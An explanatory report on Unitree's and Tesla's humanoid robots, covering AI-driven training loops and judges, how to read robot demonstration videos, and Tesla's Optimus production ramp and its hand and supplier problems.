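Suppose an AI model scores each attempt by watching the video and deciding whether the robot picked up the cup. On FailBench, which tests this ability, the best of thirteen such judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, according to Li, Luo and colleagues. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of successes and failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. If a judge is right 77% of the time in both cases and a robot succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the judge would pass about 34 attempts, more than half of them failures. If the agents then treat the passed attempts as good examples, the next policy learns to imitate failures as well as successes.

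An accurate judge doesn't fully solve this, because small tests are noisy. A robot with a true success rate of 70% will score nine or ten out of ten in about one test in seven. A loop that tries many versions and keeps the best scorer will therefore tend to pick one that got lucky. People running such a loop need to test the winner again, preferably on cups the agents have never used.

It also helps to have different agents write the control program and the test for it. Li, Luo and colleagues describe PyRUA-DataFarm, a system in which one agent writes the test for success, and the test is fixed before another agent writes the control program. An independent reviewer checks every recorded attempt before it becomes training data. Policies trained this way succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of recordings of human-controlled robots. Wang's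 October summary suggests that Unitree's model both writes the code and scores it. If so, Unitree has less of the protection that this separation provides.

Language models write code cheaply, but running it takes time and money. One system that wrote obstacle courses for training robot dogs needed about $15 of language-model use and about 24 hours on eight graphics processors for a full run in simulation. On a real robot, 50 one-minute attempts for each of 40 versions of the cup policy would take more than 33 hours.

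Adding robots speeds up learning, but not in proportion. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, Xiao and colleagues cut the time from roughly five hours to two by using eight robots instead of one. Each robot stood idle for a larger share of the time because the agents spent longer reading each other's work, and the language-model use needed to reach a working policy rose much faster than the time fell. Three coding agents solved the block task in simulation with hand-written rules, but two of them failed with the same approach on a real robot.

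### Three meanings of "self-evolving"

These experiments aim to automate engineers' work. AI agents read, program and test, and the robot receives a better policy at the end. For the cup, an engineer might spend an hour on a skill that used to take a month. The robot doesn't need to learn anything while it is in someone's kitchen.

A robot that learns on the job, by contrast, retains something from its failures. If it drops a cup on Tuesday, it grips the next one more firmly on Wednesday. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) uses "self-evolving" in its title in roughly this sense. Its coding agent revises the robot's control programs as it works and stores skills and lessons for later. After an error, the agent has to continue from whatever state its actions have left the scene in.

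The strongest meaning is a system that improves its own ability to improve. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this physical recursive self-improvement and proposes a strict test for it. The old and new versions of the improvement procedure get the same robot, experience and budget. The new version has to produce a better robot on several tasks, and an evaluator that the system cannot influence has to confirm the result. A system might pass if it had changed its own way of diagnosing failures and could now learn to open drawers in half as many trials, but a better grip on the cup would not count.

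None of the work that Zhou and colleagues survey passes this test. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), another survey, likewise finds that most systems improve themselves in some way but few change the process by which they improve.

Wang described automating engineers' work. 于 reported in August that the aim was to automate much of the development cycle, and 企业家杂志 gave a similar account in October. Wang also compared the project with work inside the leading AI companies. 证券时报 reported him saying that these companies had "basically" achieved self-evolving models, which write programs and collect data but still get some guidance from people.

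He does expect robots at work to send back data that improves the models. That would be a form of learning on the job, although Unitree's system would do the learning, not each robot. He also expects the loop to become more capable every month because foundation models are getting better, but most of that progress would come from companies such as OpenAI. If Unitree replaced GPT-6 with its successor and the loop then worked better, OpenAI would have improved the loop. By Zhou and colleagues' standard, that would not be recursive self-improvement, though a customer might not care.

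Zhou and colleagues rank systems from L0 to L5, with L0 for any system that depends on people's scores while it improves. Unitree's loop, as Wang described it in August, would probably be L0. If the AI did all the scoring and the robots got better, the loop could reach L1 for a single task or L3 for several.

There is some evidence for another of Wang's hopes, that the system will accumulate skills. In *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (Kuroki, Kawaharazuka and Tang, 2026), a coding agent wrote and improved programs for four simulated kitchen tasks, then received those programs as references for nine new tasks. It succeeded 57.0% of the time with them, 45.2% with no references, and 41.5% with only the first drafts of the old programs. Improving the old programs therefore seems to have made them useful for new tasks. The 12-point gain is encouraging, but it was measured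 in a simulator and is far from showing that a robot can handle most requests in an unfamiliar house.

### How Tesla trains Optimus

According to Elluswamy and Musk, Optimus would learn first by watching people, then by trial and error in simulation and at the planned Optimus Academy.

Tesla and Unitree hardly differ on the source of their training data. Wang also wants most of the pretraining data to come from recordings of people and the rest from real robots. Both companies prefer recordings of people because they are plentiful, while recordings of robots are scarce.

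Human video lacks the control data that Tesla could collect from its cars. When a person drives a Tesla, the car can record the driver's steering and braking along with the camera images, so every moment of driving comes with an example of the right command. A video of a worker lifting a cup shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or what commands the robot's motors would need. Engineers can get those commands through teleoperation, but that takes one operator per robot. They can also estimate the hand's movements from the video and translate them to the robot. This is easier when the robot's hand resembles a human one, so Tesla's trouble with the hands affects its training method as well as its manufacturing.

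Simulation and practice are supposed to fill in what the video leaves out. A simulated Optimus could try many grips on a cup and learn which ones hold. Practice with real robots in the Academy would then reveal where the simulator was wrong. Robots working in Tesla's factories could supply more data.

The Academy would face the same difficulties as Unitree's loop. At one attempt per minute, even 10,000 robots, the low end of Musk's plan, would make 600,000 attempts an hour. No staff could watch them all, so Tesla would need automatic scoring accurate enough to learn from, and robots or machines that could put everything back in place. The experiment with eight robots suggests that each extra robot may help less than the last. Tesla could do better because its robots would practise many different tasks and pool the results in one model, while the eight stations in that experiment all worked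 on the same task. Nobody has yet published a test with thousands of robots.

In Musk's account, Tesla would automate the robots' practice but engineers would still design the training, whereas Unitree wants agents to do much of the design. The two approaches could easily be combined. Tesla could use coding agents to write rewards for its Academy, and Unitree would need many robots for its agents to test more than a few ideas a day.

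### What outsiders could check

Unitree has published more than Tesla has. Developers can download some of the UnifoLM models and try them on a G1, but they can't try the self-evolving system. The test results Wang did discuss came from experiments with GPT-6, another company's general model, and not from the self-evolving loop.

Tesla's account comes mostly from what its executives told investors. The company has described what goes into the training, but not how many hours of human recordings it has, how much of the learning happens in simulation, or how often Optimus succeeds with an object it has not seen before. The Information's sources said that the robot generalised poorly, and Tesla has released no test results that would confirm or refute this.

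The university and Nvidia teams stated their tasks, the number of trials and the help people gave, so readers can find the weak points in their results. A comparable report on the cup task from either company would need to give the success rate on cups and tables not in the training data, the number of attempts, and the hours engineers spent on the skill. The hours are especially important for Unitree's project because the loop is meant to save engineers' time.

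## What the robots had done without a human operator

There were no detailed test reports, so most of the public evidence about what Unitree's and Tesla's robots could do without an operator came from short videos and executives' remarks, which can mislead even when the companies are honest.

### How to judge a robot video

A viewer needs to know who or what was controlling the robot, whether the robot had rehearsed the task, how many attempts failed, whether the maker changed the video's speed, and whether the setting was new to the robot.

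Any one of the answers can change how much a clip shows. A robot that repeats a stored dance has no operator, but it isn't deciding anything either. Editing hides failures, because a robot that succeeds once in five attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes, and one success is enough for a video. At ten times normal speed, a minute of fumbling lasts six seconds. A robot that tidies the room where engineers trained it may fail in a different room.

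### GPT-6 at the controls

In Hangzhou in October, Wang described two tests in which OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, controlled a Unitree robot. In one, Unitree's staff used a written prompt to have a robot paint a picture. They had not written a complex program for the task, according to 企业家杂志, and the robot changed paints and washed its brush without further help. In the other, a robot recognised a Go board and placed stones accurately on it. Wang repeatedly said that both tests involved "zero training".

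He meant that nobody had trained GPT-6 for painting or Go. But OpenAI had trained it on an enormous amount of other material, and somebody had to connect it to the robot's cameras and motors. Tests by people outside Unitree give a better idea of how much other software this connection needs.

*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, describes a robot arm costing about $150 that painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge under the control of a model called Astra. The model planned where to put the brush down and checked the picture through a camera as it worked. In this kind of set-up, the model uses a camera image to choose the next action and outputs a position for the gripper. A conventional program calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there (inverse kinematics), the motors move, and the model receives a new image.

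Researchers at Stanford University connected GPT-6 to a Unitree G1 in a similar way. According to 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」*, published on 30 September, the model chose what to do and carried it out by calling ready-made functions that the researchers had given it. The navigation function used a stored memory of the space. The grasping function used the camera to keep correcting the hand's path, and other software moved the whole body.

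The work is divided like this partly because a legged robot has to correct its balance many times a second, and a large model takes much longer than that to reason about an image. 机器之心 mentions a test in which Astra directly controlled a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second. The run lasted five seconds because the model could not keep up. So Unitree's painting robot almost certainly relied on older control software too, and "zero training" fairly describes only the painting.

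The outside tests also include a count of failures, which Wang's accounts lack. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Twenty attempts is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be luck. A bowl allows an error of a few centimetres, while a puzzle slot may allow a millimetre or less.

Painting and Go are closer to the bowl than to the puzzle because they tolerate small errors. A brushstroke can land three millimetres to the left without ruining the picture. The lines on a standard Go board are a little over two centimetres apart, so a stone can land several millimetres off and still be on the right point. Mixing paint is more demanding, and Wang singled it out at a trade fair in Shanghai on 5 November, saying that getting the colour right takes considerable precision. But a robot that mixes the wrong green can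 look at it and add more yellow, while one that drops a glass can't correct the mistake.

Wang said that GPT-6 was steering the robot and that nobody had trained it for the task. Neither 企业家杂志 nor VnExpress' *CEO Unitree khoe robot hình người có thể vẽ tranh* (2026), which covers the Shanghai speech, gives the number of attempts or the playback speed of the video. In Shanghai, Wang showed videos instead of having a robot paint on stage, and VnExpress cites the South China Morning Post's view that this may have made the demonstration less persuasive. It would also help to see the prompt, because the model would have to work out much more from "Paint a bridge" than from a page of instructions that lists where the brush, the water and each colour are.

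When Chen visited Unitree's factory in early November, his host told him that Wang had sent a G1 controlled by GPT-6 to another room for water, and that it had slowly returned with a bottle. Chen did not see this himself, and he gives no date, time or number of attempts. The errand is still a better test of a household robot than painting, because the robot had to walk somewhere, find an object, grasp it and come back. The unflattering detail about its speed makes the story more believable. The most important missing detail is how familiar the robot was with the building. If it already had a map and the bottle stood alone on a table, the errand was much easier than the same request in a stranger's home.

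### Where Wang drew the limits

Wang saw limits in GPT-6 as a robot brain. 极客公园 quotes him as saying that planning and navigation were "in a certain sense" already solved, but he thought robots still had difficulty using their hands. According to 企业家杂志, he said picking up an object was relatively easy, while assembling precision parts was harder because the robot has to keep adjusting to the position of the part and the force on it. He also said current models were clearly weak at noticing changes around them and correcting their mistakes in time.

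The weakness in correcting mistakes may matter more than it seems, because household jobs have many steps. Suppose a robot gets each step right 95% of the time, as Astra did with the block and the bowl. If it can't recover from an error, it will finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time. If it notices each error and gets one more try with the same odds, it will finish 95% of the time without being any more dexterous.

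In Shanghai, Wang described the remaining problem as a gap in "the last millimetre" between the AI's commands and the robot's movements. Unitree's prospectus, dated May 2026, gives the repeatability of two hands that the company sells, meaning how closely a fingertip returns to the same place after the same command. The figure is plus or minus one millimetre for the five-fingered Dex5-1 and plus or minus two for the three-fingered Dex3-1. Either hand can therefore be a millimetre out even when the camera locates the object correctly.

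When people can't see what their hands are doing, they rely on touch, for example to fit a plug into a socket behind a cupboard. Unitree's Dex5-1 hand has 94 touch sensors, but a general model that works from camera images can't use them unless engineers give it the readings in a form it can interpret, and quickly enough to be useful.

Robots do precise work better when engineers train them for the specific task. In ENPIRE, an Nvidia-led project, two-armed robots trained to fit pins into four-millimetre holes succeeded almost every time, with retries. Astra, which had no such training for the puzzle piece, succeeded in 2 out of 20 attempts. So far, robots can make only rough attempts at tasks they haven't been trained for, and a general household robot would need to do such tasks precisely.

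### Unitree's own model for household tasks

Unitree has also trained a model on real robots. *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, which Unitree presented in September. The single model covers 64 tasks, 54 at a table and ten involving the whole body. It folds towels, puts away tableware, makes a bed, takes out rubbish and loads a washing machine.

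The 64 tasks are better evidence of breadth than of the strong generalisation 智东西 says they confirm. Unitree trained the model for about 2,500 hours on real robots, or roughly 39 hours per task if all of that time went into those tasks. A single model that can do 64 trained jobs is an advance on the older practice of building one model per demonstration, and it saves a customer from switching software between jobs. A test of generalisation would use a job the model had not been trained on, or the same bed in another house.

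The outlet also reports that the part of the system that interprets images beat GPT-6 Astra on some tests of spatial understanding. On Where2Place, which tests whether a model can point to a suitable spot in a picture, Unitree's model scored 82.0 and Astra 69.0. That is impressive for a model with only about four billion parameters. A robot needs this ability to decide where to put a plate, but the test doesn't measure whether it can put the plate there without dropping it.

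### Kung fu and the H2-X

Unitree's best-known videos are of robots fighting, dancing and doing somersaults. The company's prospectus uses a distinction common in the Chinese robotics industry between a robot's "brain", the software that understands the surroundings, makes decisions and plans tasks, and its "cerebellum", which controls movement, gait and balance. The stunts are mostly evidence of how well the cerebellum and the motors work.

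In a choreographed kick, the engineers know the intended movement in advance. Following that movement while keeping the robot upright is difficult, but the controller doesn't have to decide whether to kick. The prospectus says that the H2 can precisely reproduce highly dynamic movements, and that the basic versions of the G1, R1 and H2 walk, run and dance as set functions in response to standard commands. A G1 may well dance without anyone steering its limbs and still not be choosing its movements.

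The H2-X video of 21 October shows harder stunts. 极客公园 lists a kick that dents a car door, a car lifted by hand and a somersault from a four-metre platform. A robot falling from that height lands at about 32 kilometres an hour, so its legs and joints must be very strong if the clip is genuine and unedited. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, adds that the robot fights off an intruder, frees a person trapped under a car and pulls a pedestrian out of traffic. It also notes that the video doesn't show whether an operator was steering the robot.

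The robots in these scenes seem to use judgement because the story calls for it. A real bodyguard has to tell an intruder from a visiting cousin, and someone who frees a trapped person has to know where to lift the car so that it doesn't roll back onto them. In a staged scene, the film crew has decided all this beforehand. The scene would look the same on film whether the robot recognised the victim, followed a fixed routine or obeyed a person with a controller. Unitree also gives the H2-X a battery life of about eight hours, against roughly three for the H2, but the caption describes the eight hours as standing time.

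Balance and power still matter, because a home robot that falls over when a dog runs into it would be dangerous however well it reasons. Unitree seems to have improved a lot from a year earlier. In Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026), Wang says robot fights have become duller because the machines now stay on their feet after heavy blows.

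In the same speech, on 5 November, Wang said that within the previous month or two Unitree had got two robots to fight each other fully autonomously. He said a world model processed what each robot saw and selected its next move in real time. Each robot could perform a dozen to about 20 actions, and Wang thought training could in theory raise that number to hundreds or thousands.

If the account is right, the robots had no operator and could not simply repeat a routine, because the opponent's moves were not fixed. That makes the fight better evidence of autonomy than anything in the H2-X video. But the judgement involved is limited, because the robot picks one of about 20 moves against a familiar type of opponent and risks only a punch if it chooses badly. The same skill would help little with washing dishes.

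Visitors to Unitree's October conference could not have told by watching which robots were autonomous. Some robots played table tennis or performed with a diabolo, a spinning toy on a string, and 极客公园 photographed staff controlling robots remotely. The outlet also found security robots there that were more practical than the H2-X. The head of a company that adapts robot dogs for patrols said that they already do night rounds of housing estates and business parks in place of guards, and that a person can take over remotely in an emergency. This autonomy is modest, but the division of labour between robot and operator is clearer than in the bodyguard film.

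### One factory robot, two descriptions

On 13 February 2026, Unitree posted a video of a humanoid doing assembly work in its factory. The company credited its UnifoLM-X1-0 model and called the scene "an actual deployment". By November the video had 28 million views, according to Chen.

Unitree's prospectus for investors instead describes the same work as 试点部署测试, or "pilot deployment testing", which it says the model completed in the company's factory in early 2026. It also says the model can assemble joint motors and do similar tasks autonomously. According to Chen, the prospectus also states that assembly is "currently mainly manual".

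The two descriptions agree on the most important point, that an AI model was doing the work and not an operator. They differ on how far the factory depended on it. A pilot is a trial in a real workplace to find out whether a machine is good enough, while in a deployment, as most readers would understand the word, the factory counts on the machine for part of its output. The post isn't strictly false, since the robot was in a factory and a pilot deployment is a deployment of a sort. But the prospectus is the better guide, because a company that misleads investors in a share prospectus can face legal consequences. The prospectus is also promotional, however, and calls the test major progress by world standards.

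The setting was very favourable for a real workplace, because Unitree designed the motors, ran the factory and trained the model. It could arrange the parts to suit the robot and stop the line at will. Neither the post nor the prospectus's description of the test gives a failure rate. To judge whether the pilot had become a deployment, an outsider would want to know how many motors the robots assembled in a normal week and how often a person had to step in. Chen saw mainly people when he walked through the motor building nearly nine months after the video.

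### What Tesla had shown

Tesla's event near Los Angeles in October 2024 gave viewers a reason to be suspicious of its demonstrations. Optimus prototypes mixed with the guests, chatted and served drinks. Bloomberg reported a few days later that people had controlled some of the robots' abilities remotely, although the robots could walk without outside control. Many companies use teleoperation, and there is nothing scandalous about using it at a party, but guests could easily have thought the robots were chatting and serving drinks on their own, when this most human-like behaviour needed a human operator.

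The fullest account of what Optimus V3 robots did in 2026 came from The Information's unnamed sources, not from a demonstration. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarised it for Electrek. According to that account, Tesla used most of the robots internally for testing, training and data collection. Some worked in Tesla's factories, but only under supervision in tightly controlled areas, and each was programmed for specific tasks. The robots could not handle general work. Tesla planned to sell a different version, which still had to meet stricter standards of durability and reliability.

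It is unclear from the account how much of the factory work Optimus did alone. "Supervised" could mean that someone only stood nearby with a stop button, as people do around many industrial machines, without teleoperating the robot. "Programmed for specific tasks" could mean that engineers wrote out every movement or that they trained a separate network for each job. Robots that collect training data may have had an operator for part of the time.

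The claim about weak generalisation is better supported than most anonymous reporting, because Musk said much the same in public. In July he said that no humanoid could do generalised tasks. According to Lambert, he said on the October earnings call that Tesla was still working through problems with the robot's AI architecture, meaning the system's basic design and not just the amount of data.

On that call, Musk also promised a video within a month or two that would show Optimus doing tasks nobody had pre-programmed. His complaint that many humanoid demonstrations are scripted is a fair criticism of much of the industry, and his own video can be judged by the same standard.

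Musk repeated the promise in November. *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展！马斯克：两个月内放出交互视频* (科创板日报, 2026), a report in a Chinese financial newspaper, says he told an interviewer that Tesla would release a genuine demonstration of Optimus in everyday interaction within two months. That moved the latest date from about 21 December to mid-January, and may also have changed what the video would show. The prototypes appeared to talk to people and respond to gestures in 2024, so a video of everyday interaction would need to make especially clear that no human was operating the robot. One long take in an unfamiliar kitchen, at normal speed and with the failures left in, would be stronger evidence of that than a polished montage.

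Tesla's next AI demonstration was of software and involved no robot. On 2 December, 함 (2026) reported in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* that Musk had unveiled "Groktimus", an AI that controls a computer in real time and plays games on it. It combines Tesla's vision technology for cars and robots with Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX. 함 describes the demonstration as a display of technology for the general control of Optimus, and notes that foreign media wanted the technology verified.

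The games are relevant to the delay that ended Astra's attempt at walking after five seconds, which a model that can see and react in real time might avoid. But a mouse click always does what the player intended, while a robot's grip can slip or need to be firmer because an object is wet. Success at games would support Wang's existing view that planning is nearly solved, but it would leave the problem of the last millimetre unsolved.

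Days later, on 5 and 6 December, Tesla exhibited an Optimus robot in London and invited people to take selfies with it, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026). The site calls the event a showcase, not a sales launch, and relies on posts from Tesla-focused accounts for what happened. The robot waved to visitors, but an operator, a stored routine or an AI model could have produced the wave.

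### The demonstrations compared

Unitree had disclosed more than Tesla about what its robots did without an operator, though most of the evidence was Unitree's own account. Of the entries below, only the two arm tests have a published count of attempts, and neither used a humanoid. "In control" refers to the person or system that chose the robot's actions, according to the source in the last column.

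| Date | Task | In control | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Optimus prototypes chat and serve drinks | People at a distance, for some abilities | Bloomberg |
| 13 February 2026 | Humanoid assembles parts in Unitree's factory | Unitree's UnifoLM-X1-0 | Unitree, in its post and its prospectus |
| By September 2026 | Optimus does set tasks in Tesla's plants | Task-specific programs, with supervisors present | Unnamed sources of The Information, through Lambert |
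| September 2026 | Arm puts block in bowl (19 of 20) and fits puzzle piece (2 of 20) | GPT-6 Astra, with conventional joint control | Outside testers, through 机器之心 |
| September 2026 | 64 trained tasks, including folding towels and making a bed | Unitree's UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 | Unitree, through 智东西 |
| September 2026 | G1 navigates and grasps | GPT-6, calling ready-made functions | Stanford researchers, through 雷峰网 |
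| 21 October 2026 | H2-X kicks, lifts a car and somersaults | Unknown | Unitree's video |
| Described 22 October 2026 | Robot paints, washes its brush and places Go stones | GPT-6 Astra | Wang, through 企业家杂志 |
| Described early November 2026 | G1 fetches a bottle of water | GPT-6 | A host at Unitree, through Chen |
| Described 5 November 2026 | Two robots fight each other | Unitree's world model | Wang, through Global Times |
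| Reported 2 December 2026 | AI plays computer games, with no robot | Groktimus | Musk, through 함 |
| 5–6 December 2026 | Optimus waves to visitors in London | Unknown | Posts from Tesla-focused accounts, through Modern Robotics |

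## How close Tesla was to 20,000 robots a week

The latest published estimate of Optimus output was "several hundred" robots a week, in August 2026. If that means 300 to 900, Tesla was making 1.5% to 4.5% of the 20,000 a week in TechRadar's headline. Production was rising and Musk intended to reach 20,000, but three days before the article appeared he had said it would take at least another year.

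### The figures and who gave them

The output figures come from unnamed sources in The Information's September report. According to Lambert's summary, Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in small test batches in the second quarter, and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted a continuous automated line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually about 20,000.

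Tesla has not confirmed the first three figures. Musk used the fourth on the 21 October earnings call. Lambert reported that Musk said the mostly installed line at Fremont would need at least a year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 a week.

| Period | Robots a week | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | A few dozen | Output, in test batches | The Information's unnamed sources |
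| August 2026 | Several hundred | Output | The Information's unnamed sources |
| End of 2026 | More than 1,000 | Capacity sought | The Information's unnamed sources |
| October 2027 at the earliest | About 20,000 | Target | Musk, on the October call |

The managers' year-end goal was a production line capable of making 1,000 robots a week. Tesla could meet that goal by getting the machines ready and still make only 400 robots a week if it lacked good parts.

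Tesla's written updates contain less than Musk's remarks. The quarterly table of installed manufacturing capacity in *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed Optimus in California and Texas as under construction, with a dash where products in full production have a number. In a note below the table, Tesla warned that installed capacity is not the current production rate and that problems may emerge as production approaches capacity. In its second-quarter update, Tesla said that construction for Optimus had begun at Fremont after it removed the Model S and Model X lines, and that it expected production later in the year.

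In the 21 October update, Tesla labelled the Fremont operation an "Early Ramp" and gave no annual capacity or production rate, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). Without those numbers, outsiders had no way to check the August figure. Their absence isn't a sign that output was low, because a company has little reason to publish the capacity of an unfinished line.

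It is also unclear what the August figure counts. On Tesla's July call, Musk said the company would "soon start production with Optimus", although The Information reported that it had been making dozens a week for months. He was probably leaving out robots made in test batches. The several hundred robots a week in August could have come from the new high-volume line, an enlarged version of the test set-up, or both. If most came from the test set-up, the figure shows that Tesla can build a few hundred robots a week with a lot of manual work, but it is little evidence of how well the new line runs.

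Musk's most recent remarks, reported on 4 December in EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026), did not include a number of robots. Two days later, Hale (2026) pointed this out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, an article for the technology site Meikuio, and noted that Musk had given the same late-2027 window in October. "Large-scale" could mean 20,000 robots a week or 2,000, which would still be large by industry standards. When Musk gave a number in October, he added that reaching it might take longer than a year.

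### What 20,000 a week would involve

A factory running nonstop would have to finish a robot every 30 seconds to make 20,000 a week (about 1.04 million a year). At 300 a week, it would finish one every 34 minutes. If Tesla ran the line for 100 hours a week instead of 168, it would have to finish one every 18 seconds to make 20,000.

Assembling a whole robot takes longer than 30 seconds, so the work is divided among a series of stations. Each station has about 30 seconds to do its job before the next robot arrives. A job that takes five minutes needs ten copies of the station working side by side, so a factory can't get from 300 to 20,000 just by having everyone work faster.

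Tesla built 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter, or about 35,700 a week, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a report on Tesla's results by the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology. At full speed, the Optimus line would make more than half as many machines as all of Tesla's car plants together. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Tesla, since a 70-kilogram robot needs far less metal and floor space than a car. But the line would also need 40,000 robot hands a week, a part that cars don't have.

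To get from 300 robots a week to 20,000, Tesla has to multiply its output by 67, which takes about six doublings. Starting from 900 a week, it would take about four and a half, so the vagueness of "several hundred" makes a difference of only about one and a half doublings. If output was 300 a week in mid-August 2026, Tesla has to double it every two and a half months for 15 months to reach 20,000 in the middle of the fourth quarter of 2027.

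The same quarterly results show how far output can fall short of installed capacity. 苏 lists capacity for more than 2.25 million Model 3 and Model Y cars a year across four plants. Tesla built 457,387 of these mature products in the third quarter, a yearly pace of 1.83 million, or at most 81% of capacity. It built only 7,004 other vehicles, a yearly pace of about 28,000, while its Texas plant alone had installed capacity for more than 125,000 Cybertrucks and more than 125,000 Cybercabs, its driverless taxis. Production trouble may not explain the whole gap, because weak demand can also leave a line idle and the Cybercab was new. Still, an estimate based on those Texas capacity figures would have been about nine times actual output. A robot line that is "mostly installed" likewise may produce far less than its capacity. In 苏's condensed record of the October call, Musk makes a weaker claim,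 that most of the equipment had arrived.

### The trouble at Fremont

Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May and gave their space at Fremont to Optimus. Lambert reports that workers and engineers from the two cars moved to the robot, along with dozens more from the Model Y. The conversion gave Tesla a building and people who know how to run a production line, but presumably few useful machines, because equipment for welding and painting car bodies can't assemble a robot's wrist. Most of the robot line must therefore be new, and engineers have to adjust new machines for months before they run reliably.

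The hands caused the most trouble. According to Tiarsmith, each hand reportedly contains more than 100 screws and small components, and people still fit them. With two hands per robot, making 20,000 robots a week would mean fitting more than four million of these parts every week.

The labour would be expensive, but it alone would not stop Tesla. If each part takes 30 seconds to fit, which is only a guess, a hand would take 50 minutes, and about 830 full-time workers could build all 40,000 in a week. Mistakes are a bigger problem. If the workers fit 999 out of every 1,000 parts correctly, about 18% of the robots would still have at least one badly fitted part in their hands, and Tesla would have to find and repair about 3,600 robots a week. Machines could do the work more consistently, but it makes little sense to build them until the engineers have stopped redesigning the hand.

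The Information's sources said the hands were also fragile and described trouble with sensors. Tesla confirmed part of this on the October call, when one of its Optimus engineers said the hand was one of the hardest areas of the hardware and that some custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Lambert adds that Musk agreed the hand was the main issue. The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and unlike human skin they don't heal. A harder covering would last longer but probably make the grip worse.

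Misaligned parts can also stop the assembly line. A worker can nudge a bracket into place if it is a millimetre out, but an automated station tends to jam or to fasten the bracket where it lies. On a continuous line, a jam soon stops the stations before and after it. An hour's stoppage loses Tesla about two robots at 300 a week and would lose about 120 at 20,000, so the factory can tolerate many faults now that it could not at full speed.

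The sources also said that suppliers could not maintain quality at high volume, a common problem with new parts. A supplier can make the first few hundred gears slowly and measure every one. To make tens of thousands, it has to use several machines that differ slightly, with tools that wear down, and its inspectors can check only a sample.

Tesla's executives described the suppliers more favourably in July. Karn Budhiraj said on Tesla's call that suppliers were investing in parts suited to robots, such as flexible circuits and small metal parts formed in moulds, and that Tesla makes a part itself when it can't find a good partner. This doesn't contradict the September report, because a supplier can spend heavily on a new factory and still ship bad gears from it for the first year. If Tesla makes the gears itself, it gets more control but also has to solve whatever made them difficult.

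By December, Tesla had publicly acknowledged the trouble with the hands and gears. The claims about the number of screws, the misaligned parts and the complaints about suppliers still rested on anonymous sources. They are plausible, since one would expect such problems on a new line for a new product, but that also makes them easy to believe on weak evidence.

### Why one part can hold back the whole robot

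Tesla can't put a robot to work without its left hand, even if every other part is ready. If the makers of every other part can supply 2,000 robots a week and the hand workshop can supply only 300, Tesla gets 300 robots a week and a growing surplus of other parts. If engineers then double the output of hands, the factory may find that it has gears for only 450 robots. Production therefore tends to rise in steps, staying flat while engineers work on whichever part is slowest.

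The more new parts a product has, the more likely it is that at least one will be late. If each new part has a 95% chance of being ready by a given date, a product with five new parts has a 77% chance of having them all ready, and a product with fifty has an 8% chance. This calculation assumes the parts are independent, which isn't quite true because the same engineers and suppliers work on many of them. Musk told investors in July that the difficulty of a production ramp is proportionate to how new the parts are, which, by this calculation, if anything understates the problem.

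In the same remarks he said that production would follow an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then level, and that the first portion would be "quite flat and long". Output of a few hundred robots a week is therefore poor evidence that the project has failed, but it is equally poor evidence that the steep part is coming, because a product that never gets past its early problems also starts with low output.

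Even Tesla's car plants have this problem, though they have been making most of their models for years. Lars Moravy, who is in charge of vehicle engineering, said on the October call that the plants had run at record speed in the third quarter, but that the slowest process or part still limited their output.

AI chips may later become the main limit on robot production, since Musk expects a shortage unless Tesla builds its Terafab plant. In October, according to 苏, he aimed for volume production of useful chips there around the third quarter of 2028. That is more than half a year after the window he has given for making robots at scale. Until Terafab is producing chips, Tesla depends on Samsung and TSMC to make them and on Micron for memory. These suppliers may be able to provide enough for a million robots a year, but Tesla's cars and data centres also need chips.

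Tesla was also still changing the design. Its planned switch to the AI5 chip in spring 2027 would give the robot a new computer in the middle of the production ramp. Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's finance chief, said in October that engineers were still making so many changes that it was too early to tell whether Optimus would meet its target cost. Each change to a part can mean new tools at a supplier, old stock to scrap and more adjustments on the production line, so Tesla has a good reason not to build V3 as fast as it can.

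### What Tesla did with the robots

Tesla and the anonymous sources agree that most of the robots stayed at the company. 苏's report on the third-quarter results says the first robots from the new line would do internal work and gather training data.

The reported plan to sell a different version from V3 seems to conflict with Tesla's description of the robots as "production-quality", but Musk came close to confirming the plan on the October call. According to 苏's record, he expected to start customer deliveries and reach the volume-production version in about a year, if the software, dexterity, durability and new chip all went to plan. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026), a brief for the trade site Manufacturing Dive, reported that customer shipments could be ready "by next year", which on Musk's schedule means the last weeks of 2027.

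Until those deliveries begin, Tesla has no stated use for 20,000 robots a week. The largest use it has announced is the Optimus Academy, which needs 10,000 to 20,000 robots in total. A line at full speed would build that many in a week at most. It would take 10 to 20 weeks at 1,000 a week, and about 33 to 67 weeks at 300 a week. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether it kept up 300 a week after mid-August, but if it did, it had built almost 5,000 more robots by early December, about half of the Academy's minimum.

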